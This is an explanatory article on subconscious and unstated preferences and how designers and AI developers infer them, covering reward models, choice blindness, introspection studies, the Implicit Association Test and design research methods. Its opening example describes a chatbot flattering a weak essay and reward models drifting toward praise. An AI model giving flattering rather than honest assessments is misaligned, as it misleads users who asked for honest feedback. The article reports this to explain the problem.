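# Aligning AI design with users' subconscious preferences

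## What is a subconscious preference?

A subconscious preference is a stable tendency to like or choose something, when the person has not noticed the tendency or cannot report it. For example, someone may keep rating a chatbot's longer answers higher without ever having thought about length. Designers of websites, apps and AI systems try to infer such preferences from clicks, scrolling, eye movements, brain signals and conversation, and build products to fit them. Search engines and recommender systems (software that picks which video or product to show next) have used clicks for more than twenty years. AI assistants have extended the practice, because an assistant that writes, books or buys for someone has to decide many details that the person never mentioned.

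A designer who infers a preference may misread what the person wants, or may correctly identify an impulse that the person wishes designers would leave alone. An ordinary exchange with a chatbot can illustrate most of the terms needed to distinguish these two failures.

### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

Suppose a user pastes a draft essay into a chatbot and asks for honest comments. The chatbot replies that the draft is strong and suggests changing a few words. The user is pleased and gives the reply a thumbs-up. A week later, a friend points out that the main argument doesn't work, and the user wishes the chatbot had been harsher.

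A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Here, the user said they wanted honest comments. A revealed preference is what an observer infers a person wants from their choices or actions. The user's thumbs-up suggests a preference for praise. A reflective preference is what a person would endorse wanting after informed thought. For this user, it was tougher criticism, which they came to want only after learning something new about the draft.

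*Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) traces the idea of revealed preference to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938 and that of stated preference to Kroes and Sheldon in 1988. People do not always state their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can shift their answers. Behaviour is easier for a system to collect, but *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) points out that it gives reliable information only about choices people face in real life.

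That limit matters for the essay, because the user never saw a harsher reply. Strictly, a preference is a comparison between alternatives, while a thumbs-up is a judgement of one thing on its own. *Recognising the importance of preference change* notes that people can judge the same object differently when they compare it with alternatives than when they judge it alone. Reading the thumbs-up as "prefers praise to criticism" therefore adds a comparison the user did not make.

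Reflective preferences are even harder to identify, because no one can directly observe them at any given moment. The user's regret is evidence, but in hindsight the user may overestimate how welcome criticism would have been at the time. The preference may not even have existed then. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people rarely have a fully formed preference in new situations, and that they form one by reflecting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the stronger claim that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences can serve as proxies for values but should not be the target of alignment. On that view, the thumbs-up and the later regret are both evidence of an underlying value, perhaps that the user cares about writing well.

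Companies already use this idea in the guidance they write for their models. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its chatbot Claude to behave, and it accepts a user's reliance on Claude where the user "would endorse" it "on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and so might endorse relying on Claude, but someone who has said they want to improve their own skills might not.

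### Three kinds of unstated preference

An unstated preference is any preference the user has not expressed, whether or not the user is aware of it. The category includes three kinds of preference that otherwise have little in common.

Users sometimes don't mention preferences they know they have. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C. The agent picks an itinerary with an extremely long layover. The traveller could have ruled that out in a few words had it come to mind, and the ticket may be non-refundable.

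Other preferences are ones the user would recognise if shown. The essay writer may be unable to describe useful feedback in advance, but on seeing two sets of comments may immediately prefer the one that critiques the argument paragraph by paragraph. Askell and Carlsmith describe a similar idea, "background desiderata", which are implicit standards that a user might not mention even if asked to spell out their goals. Their example is a programmer who would not want the chatbot to switch programming languages while helping with the code.

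People also have automatic wants that they would disown. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that the host will move it away.

Being aware of a preference is different from endorsing it, so a disowned want need not be subconscious. The guest in this story may be fully aware of craving the chips and still not want anyone to cater to that craving. In the strict sense, "subconscious" describes a stable taste that the person would recognise only when shown it, or a disowned want that the person has not noticed. It does not describe the traveller's dislike of long layovers.

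Writing on design and AI often fails to distinguish preferences that users are unaware of from preferences that they leave unstated. *Aligning Deep Implicit Preferences by Learning to Reason Defensively* (2025) concerns models that infer what users leave out. Its scoring instructions reserve very high marks for an inference that uncovers "a core, hidden user motivation". Such a motivation can be hidden because the user has never noticed it or because the user did not type it.

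The word "implicit" adds to the confusion, because in this field it usually describes the evidence rather than the person's state of mind. Implicit feedback is behaviour or bodily signals, such as scrolling or gaze, that researchers use as evidence of preference even though nobody gave it as a rating. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded the mouse and eye movements of people reading chatbot answers. These signals were implicit, but the readers also reported which answer they preferred, so they were conscious of their preference. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) looked for implicit signs of satisfaction in the messages that Google's software developers typed to a coding assistant. One example is "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!", whose writer was surely aware of being annoyed.

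Evidence for subconscious preferences in the strict sense is harder to find than it seems. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1,396 people who said how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them, such as factuality and creativity, and then rated 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusal wording were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text-based measures of the seven qualities. Because the survey hadn't asked about these other features, the result doesn't show that people were unaware of their preferences for them. Participants who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, so at least some people seem to have known what they liked. Experiments on self-knowledge test this awareness more directly.

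The three kinds of unstated preference call for different treatment because different things go wrong with each. An agent can settle the layover preference with a short question, but asking is worth the interruption mainly when the agent is about to do something it cannot undo. A question is less useful to the essay writer, who has no answer ready. Showing examples works better but carries some risk, because if people form preferences partly in response to what they see, whoever picks the examples has some influence over the result.

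Accurately predicting how many chips a guest will eat makes the problem worse, because the host can then supply exactly that many without knowing which wants the guest endorses. Kleinberg and colleagues do not conclude that the host should ban chips. Refilling the salad bowl is fine, a party with no chips is not the best party either, and people differ over which foods they have trouble resisting.

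The thumbs-up on the essay could reflect any of the three, and the chatbot's maker receives the same button press in each case. The user may have wanted encouragement the night before a deadline and not thought to say so. They may like a gentle tone without having noticed that they do. Or they may have enjoyed the flattery while suspecting that it didn't help.

### How recommender systems and chatbots learn from people

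How a system uses that button press depends on how it learns. A recommender system is the simpler case. A video app logs which videos each user clicks and how long they watch. Engineers train a model on the log to estimate how likely a given user is to click a given video, or how long they will watch it. The app ranks the available videos by that estimate, highest first. It then logs the user's response, and the cycle repeats.

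The app doesn't have to ask users anything, because it works from engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, time spent or replies. This relies on what Kleinberg and colleagues call a revealed-preference assumption, that platforms can learn what users want from what they do. The assumption holds well enough when people choose as they would after thinking it over, but poorly when they act on impulse.

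A chatbot learns in two broad stages. Its developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which gives it fluency and a lot of general knowledge but no particular tendency to be helpful. They then ask people to pick the best of two or more answers to the same prompt, or to score each one.

No company can have people judge every answer a chatbot might produce, so developers commonly train a second model to stand in for the judges. This is the reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, r. In a common version, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two numbers:

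P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two scores are equal, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A is 50%. If A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73%. Developers train the reward model until its predictions fit people's judgements, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's comparisons.

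Suppose many people ask a chatbot for honest comments but give higher ratings to praise. The reward model will then score praise higher for such requests, and the chatbot will drift towards praise, even for users who did want honest comments. Any regret users feel a week later won't affect the reward model unless someone records it and adds it to the training data.

The prediction can also be weak. Chang and colleagues gathered 695 side-by-side comparisons and found that reward models given only the question and the two answers picked the user's favourite about 55% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The test was hard because the answers came from widely used chatbots and seldom contained errors that a reader new to the topic would spot. Still, it shows that the text alone may reveal little about which of two decent answers a particular person will choose.

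### Why designers look for unstated preferences

Designers study clicks and eye movements partly because users seldom rate what they receive. Nam and colleagues examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google developers in the spring of 2025. The developers exchanged about 36,000 turns with the coding assistant and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on roughly 200 of them, or 0.6%. Only 2% of conversations contained any rating. The researchers attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt one's work. Chang and colleagues cite a figure of 1–3% of users for chatbots more generally. The few ratings users give are also crude. *Feedback by Design* (2026) cites research describing thumbs and short replies as noisy, sparse and skewed towards simple acceptance or rejection. A thumbs-down on the essay comments, for example, would not have shown whether they were too soft, too long or wrong.

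Requests leave out even more than ratings do. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. In one example, a developer's instructions for an AI trip advisor cover the task, the tone and the handling of bookings, but not bad weather or visas. A tourist who follows the advice could reach a border without the right papers.

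Yang and colleagues tested how well models fill such gaps by drawing up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, leaving half of them out of each prompt and checking the output. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an omitted requirement almost every time. They did much better on format (70.7%) than on requirements that apply only in certain circumstances, such as a weather warning (22.9%). The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the stronger ones met more of the omitted requirements, so current models may well do better. However, updates sometimes made models worse at meeting omitted requirements. When the prompt didn't specify that the text should be easy to skim, one new version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was 48% less likely than its predecessor to produce such text.

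Longer instructions only partly solve the problem. In the same study, models followed each requirement less reliably as the prompt included more of them. People also find such instructions hard to write. Ellis and Huang had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent to make similar choices for them. An agent with only the written instructions predicted 71% of each person's later choices, while an agent with only the earlier choices predicted 74%. Two of those earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions.

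The gap is small, and the written instructions worked better for about a quarter of the participants. But instructions an AI wrote for the same task did about as well as the full record of choices. So a good description was possible, but people had trouble producing it.

AI companies have concluded that a model should attend to more than the literal request. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, calls for models that understand human intentions and values and can use judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. An earlier post, OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, asks models to work out the user's goals and to give critical feedback, which the essay writer had requested. Askell and Carlsmith also warn against the opposite error of assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and they want Claude to ask when a request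 is genuinely ambiguous. In their example, a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want the content rewritten.

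## Can people report what drives their choices?

Asking people why they chose one product over another helps a designer only if they know the reason. Psychologists have tested whether people do for about fifty years, usually by controlling something that affects a choice and then checking whether the chooser mentions it. In some experiments almost nobody mentions it, while in others people give surprisingly accurate descriptions of how they chose.

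### Explaining a choice after making it

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published the best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons. Posing as consumer researchers, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when giving their reasons, and when asked directly whether it had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

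Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", then asked them to name a detergent. On average, memorising related pairs doubled the rate of answers such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that their mother used Tide or that they liked the box. When asked, only about a third agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them.

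To explain these results, Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people asked for a reason judge what would plausibly have caused their choice, rather than remembering how they made it. Fabric quality, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking stockings than their place on the table. As evidence, they pointed out that outsiders who had only read a description of an experiment gave much the same wrong explanations as the participants. An explanation produced this way can still be right if the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

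Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people may look along a row and hold off choosing until they have seen most of it, so the stocking choices don't show that shoppers had a hidden taste for things on the right. A shop that logged these choices would record a strong preference for the fourth pair, but it would gain nothing by stocking more of that pair, because all the pairs were identical.

### Choice blindness

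In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) altered the outcomes of people's choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph, except in three pairs, where the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected one. For some pairs, the experimenter also asked for the reasons behind the choice.

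Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes people who said afterwards that they had noticed. Participants noticed swaps somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two faces looked less alike. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Blind raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between participants' explanations for swapped photographs and their explanations for photographs they had actually chosen. Some participants justified their choice with features that only the swapped-in face had. Others described the face they had originally picked, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph in front of them, so some trace of the first choice had survived.

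Members of the same research group later switched foods and scents, and people noticed no more than a third of the swaps. People more often notice changes to opinions they care about. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites detection rates of 33–50% when experimenters reversed people's answers on moral and political questions.

Wu also tried the trick on the kind of task that companies use to train chatbots. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers and picked the better one. For four of each person's pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had picked and asked them to justify it. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that linked Lucifer to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

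The swap was hard to notice because the page showed one unfamiliar text with nothing to compare it with. Wu also used language models to judge whether participants had noticed, counting only explicit objections. Nine participants who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

A bigger problem for Wu's argument is that the swap came after the click. People's willingness to defend an answer they rejected is a good reason to distrust their written explanations, but it does not show that the original click was arbitrary. In a separate experiment, Wu trained reward models on data with some labels reversed. Reversing between a sixth and a third of them halved the average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected answers, while the accuracy figure that developers normally check barely changed. Unreliable labels could therefore do this much damage unnoticed, but the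 experiment does not measure how many labels are unreliable in practice.

People who don't mention a swap may still have noticed it. They may assume that they pressed the wrong key, or may not want to contradict the experimenter. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this by measuring pupils, which widen with surprise. In two experiments, 64 people chose between photographs on a screen, and the researchers swapped the outcome in 8 of 30 trials. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant said anything. Participants also said afterwards that they had noticed swaps they hadn't mentioned.

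The 13% and 9% figures probably understate how often people notice the swaps, but Grassi and colleagues may go too far in concluding that choice blindness is mostly a reluctance to speak up. In their first experiment, only 11 people supplied pupil data for swaps they had not reported, and a person's pupils might react to a mismatch that the person never consciously notices.

### Preferences formed by the question

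People might also accept the wrong photograph because they never had a firm preference between the two faces. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic are known for the view that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of retrieving it from memory. Their best-known evidence comes from experiments with pairs of bets, in which one bet offers a high chance of a small prize and the other a low chance of a large prize. Many people choose the safer bet but demand a higher price to sell the riskier one. If people had a stored value for each bet, they would rank the bets the same way when choosing and when pricing.

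*Malleability and inaccessibility of preferences* (Schilbach, 2020), a lecture for economics students, covers the stockings study alongside a 2003 study by Dan Ariely and colleagues of what they called "coherent arbitrariness". Ariely's team asked students whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number for items such as wine and computer accessories, then asked for the most they would pay. Students with higher digits offered considerably more, although the digits had nothing to do with the goods. Yet nearly all the students offered more for the better wine than for the cheaper one. They seem to have already had a ranking but made up the amounts on the spot.

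Asking people for reasons can also change their preferences. In 1991 Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had ranked. Students who only tasted and rated the jams came fairly close to the experts' order, while those who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam ended up much further from it. Wilson and Schooler thought the students who gave reasons had focused on features that were easy to put into words, and had then adjusted their liking to match.

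Students may have different tastes in jam from experts, so the disagreement alone does not show that the students who wrote down their reasons misjudged their own preferences. A later experiment by Wilson, Schooler and others used a better test, people's own satisfaction. Participants who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less happy with it some weeks later than those who had not. This is a problem for the idea of a reflective preference, because thinking about reasons can apparently move people away from a choice they would have stayed happy with.

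*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites experiments in which people came to like a rejected option more after an experimenter falsely presented it as their choice. An app that tells users they like something could therefore lead them to like it more.

A preference that existed before anyone asked about it should stay much the same across different ways of asking, while one produced by the question will change with the method. By this test, the students' ranking of the wines is more likely to reflect a stable preference than the prices they offered. A single click or answer isn't enough to establish a subconscious preference, because it can't distinguish between these two cases.

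### Evidence that people know their own reasons

Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that psychologists have overstated the role of the unconscious. One of their criticisms is that researchers often ask people about the wrong thing. In the stocking experiment, position predicted the choices but may not have caused them directly. Shoppers could have worked from left to right, switching to the next pair whenever it was as good as the last. A shopper who followed that rule could honestly deny that position mattered.

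A philosopher who commented on the review added that a shopper choosing among four identical pairs has no good reason to pick one over another, so any reason based on quality is bound to be wrong. The shoppers' failure may be weak evidence about ordinary choices, where the options differ and people often do have reasons. But Newell and Shanks's suggestion that the shoppers were following a conscious rule doesn't explain why they talked about quality instead of describing the rule.

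Other respondents accept part of the critique. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014), in *Why decision making may not require awareness*, agree that research has not established an "intelligent" unconscious that makes complex decisions for people, but warn against concluding that unconscious influences don't exist. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that evidence of unconscious influence is only as good as the questions used to measure awareness, but think that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence and that the mind's structure makes gaps between what people think and what they report likely.

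*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) defends introspection differently, by separating the process of deciding from the causes of the decision. For example, a shopper might accurately report comparing the fabrics without knowing what made them prefer one. This distinction may preserve introspection as a source of knowledge, but it doesn't help a designer much, because designers usually want to know what caused the preference.

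The best recent evidence that people can report what drives their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with each option described by nine attributes, such as the size of the home or the quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these reported weights with the weights that best explained the participants' choices.

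They measured the match with a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average correlation was .80 and .86 in two studies of homes and .57 in a study of films. The 147 decision scientists asked to predict the result for homes guessed .44 on average.

Morris and colleagues tested whether people's accuracy in reporting what drives their choices could come simply from watching themselves choose. They showed each person's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accuracy. The observers' correlations were lower than the choosers' by .17 for homes and .25 for films, so the choosers apparently knew something that their choices alone did not reveal.

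The conditions favoured accurate reports, because participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, and the researchers gave them a list of the attributes. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, although average accuracy stayed at .75 or above when they were excluded. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so a designer can't tell from a user's confidence whether to believe the explanation.

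These results are compatible with the stocking experiment, because position on the screen wasn't on the list of attributes. Someone could correctly report that size mattered more than the kitchen and still not realise they tended to pick whichever home appeared on the left. People seem most likely to miss influences they wouldn't think of as reasons, and the length of a chatbot's answer may be one of them.

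### How the Implicit Association Test produces a score

Some psychologists have tried to avoid self-report. Their most widely used method is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. It compares how strongly a person associates two categories with good or bad. Researchers have used it to study consumer and political preferences as well as prejudice.

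Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues (2018), in *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior*, give the example of a test about age. A computer shows faces and words one at a time, and the person sorts each by pressing one of two keys. In the first condition, young faces and good words share one key, while old faces and bad words share the other. In the second, young faces share a key with bad words, and old faces with good words. Someone who associates youth with good things should find the first condition easier, and so respond faster.

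Researchers usually turn the times into a score with a method that Greenwald, Brian Nosek and Mahzarin Banaji published in 2003. They discard any response that took more than ten seconds. They also exclude anyone who answered in under 300 milliseconds on more than a tenth of the trials, since that person was probably pressing keys without looking. Mistakes add time. The researchers then average the person's times in each condition, subtract one average from the other, and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how much that person's times varied across both conditions:

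D = (average time when young shares a key with bad − average time when young shares a key with good) / standard deviation

If the averages are 850 and 700 milliseconds and the standard deviation is 300, the score is 150 / 300, or 0.5. Dividing by the standard deviation stops people who are slow at everything from getting extreme scores. The full method calculates the score separately for a shorter and a longer set of trials, then averages the two.

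The score is relative, so a person could get 0.5 by liking young people, disliking old people, or some of each. It also reflects an association, which is not necessarily an opinion. In *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test*, a discussion among philosophers on The Brains Blog, Neil Levy points out that someone might link Black people with "bad" because they believe Black people are bad, or because they believe others treat Black people badly.

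### What the score predicts

Greenwald and three colleagues combined results from 184 samples, totalling 14,900 people, in *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009). The average correlation between IAT scores and people's behaviour, judgements or physical reactions was .274. In the samples where researchers also asked people directly about their attitudes, the answers correlated more strongly with these outcomes, at .361.

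Self-report's correlation with behaviour varied more from study to study, and it was weaker on sensitive subjects, where people may adjust their answers to make a good impression. In studies of behaviour between Black and White people, the average correlation was .236 for the IAT and .117 for self-report. The IAT's advantage does not show that it detects attitudes people are unaware of, because the same advantage would appear if people knew their attitudes and hid them.

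Frederick Oswald and colleagues were less favourable in 2013, putting the correlation for Black–White tests at .148 and writing that the IAT "provides little insight into who will discriminate against whom". Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek replied in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test* (2015) that most of the difference came from which results each team counted. The 2009 review included a result only if theory or the original researchers predicted a link. Oswald's team included anything that arguably measured discrimination, such as 33 correlations with behaviour towards White people, which averaged about zero. Under rules close to those of the 2009 review, the estimate from Oswald's data rose to .204.

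Greenwald and colleagues accept that both approaches were reasonable. They argue that even the lower figure matters socially, because a small bias can affect many people, or the same person repeatedly. This argument is sound for populations, but it does not support judging one person by their score. Greenwald and Nosek also had a stake in the argument, as officers of a non-profit organisation that develops and supplies such tests.

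Kurdi and colleagues combined 217 research reports covering 36,071 people and found that how well the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predicted behaviour depended heavily on study design. Correlations between the two averaged .37 in studies with the most suitable methods, including a close match between the test and the behaviour, and .02 in studies that scored poorly on the same features. When they considered the IAT and self-report together, each made a small separate contribution to predicting behaviour, with standardised weights of .14 for the IAT and .11 for self-report.

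If the IAT measures something unconscious, its scores should predict behaviour best when people are least aware of what the behaviour reveals. Kurdi and colleagues also tested this prediction and found no such pattern. Edouard Machery, another philosopher in the Brains Blog discussion, says that people are not really unaware of whatever the test measures.

A correlation also doesn't show that the association causes the behaviour. If it does, changing the association should change what people do. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies (87,418 participants) of procedures meant to change scores on the IAT and similar tests. Many procedures changed scores, but the effects were often weak (less than 0.3 of a standard deviation). Changes in behaviour were generally trivial, and the changes in scores did not explain them.

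There is less evidence on behaviour than the total number of studies suggests. Michael Brownstein, discussing an earlier draft that covered 426 studies, noted that only 15% had measured behaviour, and some of those had only asked people what they intended to do. Only 22 had followed people over time. A lasting change in associations might still change behaviour, but few researchers had tested that.

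The small size of these correlations seriously limits a designer who wants to adapt a product to one person. If scores and behaviour both follow a bell curve, a correlation of .274 means that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher IAT score will show more of the behaviour in question about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For self-report, with a correlation of .361, the figure is about 62%. Machery adds that a person's IAT score may be quite different from one day to the next.

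An accurate score could also mislead, as with the party guest and the chips. Alex Madva, who took part in the same discussion, expects that an IAT would show his love of cheesesteaks, which he avoids for ethical reasons.

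## How do designers find preferences that users do not state?

Designers can learn what people want without relying on the reasons people give. They watch people work, record how samples of a product make people feel, show different versions to different users, and ask people to choose between options. These methods can reveal preferences that an interview would miss, but designers still have to interpret the results.

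### Watching people at work

In *Apprenticing With the Customer*, Beyer and Holtzblatt (1995) describe asking a secretary how she started her day. She said she just came in and started. She had just arrived, so they asked her to carry on as usual, and she explained each step as she did it. She looked for anything her boss had left on her chair, checked the answering machine and the fax, then made coffee and read the counter on the copier. Her routine had a clear order, with urgent messages first and office upkeep second, but she hadn't been able to describe it in advance.

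In Beyer and Holtzblatt's method, contextual inquiry, the designer sits with someone doing real work, watches, and asks about what has just happened, much as an apprentice would with a master craftsperson. People can often explain an action while they are doing it, because each step reminds them of the next. They tend to generalise when they are away from the work. One man said he wouldn't look for a solution in a book's index because "it's never in the index". When the designers watched him look things up, they saw that the terms he tried didn't match those in the index.

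A designer who watches users work still has to interpret what they do. One user of an accounting program kept a sheet of account names and numbers beside the monitor. If the numbers were necessary but hard to remember, the designer could put the list on the screen. If they were left over from paper records, the designer could remove them. If the office still needed them for its paper records but found names easier to use, the program could accept either. Beyer and Holtzblatt recommend telling the user the interpretation and letting the user correct it.

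This check works better for facts about the job than for motives. The user probably knows whether anyone still needs the account numbers. But people readily accept explanations of their own behaviour, so they may agree with a designer's explanation just because it sounds plausible. Habits also don't always reflect preferences. The designers watched a research scientist finish a long series of mechanical calculations, and he was surprised at how inefficient he had been. Software that copied his routine would have preserved a habit he didn't endorse.

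### Kansei engineering

*Kansei* is a Japanese word for the feeling or impression that a product gives someone. *Kansei engineering as a powerful consumer-oriented technology for product development* (2002) traces Kansei engineering back about 30 years and describes its aim as turning the feeling a buyer has in mind into a design. In *Designing feelings into lower-limb prostheses* (2024), Ramstrand, Riveiro and colleagues used the method to study covers for artificial legs in Sweden.

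The researchers first used interviews and mood boards (collages of pictures and words) to collect 258 words for how artificial legs look and feel, then removed duplicates, which left 49. A panel of eight people, including two prosthesis users, sorted these into six groups and chose one word for each: natural, technological, cool, unique, functional and boring. The researchers then dropped "boring" because it was negative, so the study couldn't show which designs people found dull.

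A second group of experts chose four physical features to study: colour (neutral or colourful), form (organic or technical), surface (shiny or matt) and material (soft or hard). The researchers made and photographed 13 prosthetic legs that varied in these features. Then 53 prosthesis users rated the photographs on each word by marking a line that ran from "very little" to "very much".

The last step was to fit a model from features to feelings. For the word "natural", it has this form:

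predicted rating = average rating + colour effect + form effect + surface effect + material effect

The fitting procedure finds the effects that bring the predictions closest to the actual ratings. A designer can then see which features go with which feeling. Neutral colours, a matt surface and soft material made a leg look natural, while bright colours and hard material made it look unique. The model failed for "functional", probably because some people took the word to describe how a leg looked and others how well it worked.

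Average ratings can hide disagreement. People over 65 associated a technical form with "cool", while younger people did the opposite. The ratings also measure impressions, and someone can find a leg cool without wanting to wear it. Ramstrand and colleagues suggest that clinics ask clients what feeling they want and then offer matching designs. The method would then be used to identify the features that satisfy a stated preference, which the client may well not know.

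### A/B testing

A company can use an A/B test to find out whether a shorter sign-up page works better. It shows the old page to one randomly chosen group of visitors and the new page to another. Random assignment should make the groups alike in other respects, so a large enough difference in behaviour is probably due to the page.

Suppose 20,000 people see each page, and 1,000 (5.0%) sign up on the old one and 1,120 (5.6%) on the new one. Some of that difference could be luck, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points, so the new page probably increased sign-ups.

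An A/B test can pick up influences that visitors would never report, such as the position of an item on a table, because visitors don't have to explain their choices. But each visitor sees only one version, so the test doesn't reveal any individual's preference. A gain of 0.6 percentage points could mean that the new page won over 2% of visitors and put off 1.4%. The test also doesn't show why the new page did better, and a company that measures time spent can't tell whether visitors enjoyed themselves or felt unable to stop.

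A new version may also raise one measure and lower another, so someone has to decide whether the trade is worth it. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (2022) reports pilot studies in which data scientists and engineers who tune recommender systems at Meta chose between pairs of results, each with many measures. They took about 8 to 13 seconds per pair on average. Their choices show what the staff want from the product, which may not be what its users want.

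### Learning from pairwise choices

Designers can learn about individual preferences by showing the same person two options and asking which is better. To turn such choices into scores, they commonly use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It is the formula behind reward models, with a utility, u (how strongly people favour an option), in place of the reward model's score:

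P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Suppose people choose A over B 73 times in 100. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so A's utility is about 1 higher than B's. With only 100 choices, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 1.45. If B's utility is also 1 higher than C's, the model predicts that people would choose A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C.

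Adding ten to every utility changes none of the predictions, so two options that people love can get the same scores as two that they merely tolerate. The 73% figure for A is also ambiguous when the choices come from 100 different people. Each person might lean towards A but sometimes pick B, or 73 people might always want A and 27 always want B. In the second case, a company would do better to offer both.

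### Choosing which pair to show next

Comparing every pair of eighty designs takes 3,160 comparisons, and a design with several sliders has practically endless versions. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to find the best option with far fewer comparisons. The software starts by fitting a statistical model called a Gaussian process to a few of the person's choices. The model estimates the utility of every possible setting, including those the person has never seen, and how uncertain each estimate is. The uncertainty is greatest for settings unlike any the person has judged.

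*Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization* (2020) describes one way to pick the next pair of designs, which is to compare the best design so far with a challenger. The challenger is often the design with the highest expected improvement, meaning the average amount by which it would beat the current best, with any shortfall counted as zero.

Suppose someone is adjusting the colours of a photo, and the best version so far has a utility of 1.0. An almost identical version has an estimated utility of 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.05. A much warmer version has an estimate of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.6. The warmer version is probably worse, but it has a reasonable chance of being much better. Its expected improvement is about 0.12, compared with less than 0.001 for the almost identical version, so the software shows the warmer one. It then updates its estimates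 with the person's choice and repeats the process.

*Learning Feasibility-Aware Latent Spaces for Preference-Based Exploration of Procedural Automotive Wheel Designs* (Owaki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar method on car wheels. Forty people looked at a target wheel and picked the closest of four suggestions, 20 times per target. In one condition, the software searched all combinations of nine spoke measurements. In the other, it searched five summary dimensions derived from workable designs. Only 30,502 of 2.45 million combinations had passed the researchers' checks of shape and structure.

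After 20 choices, people got closer to the target on average with the five dimensions. The best match anyone reached was also closer for eight of the ten targets. Each choice took about 5.5 seconds, so a whole search lasted less than two minutes. However, people could see the target, so the study measures how efficiently the software follows their choices and doesn't test whether it can find a taste they didn't know they had.

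Owaki and colleagues acknowledge that defining "workable" narrowly could exclude unusual but valuable designs before anyone sees them. They also cite a 2022 study by Liwei Chan and colleagues, in which this kind of guidance helped novice designers reach better solutions but made them feel less in control.

### Models of aesthetic preference

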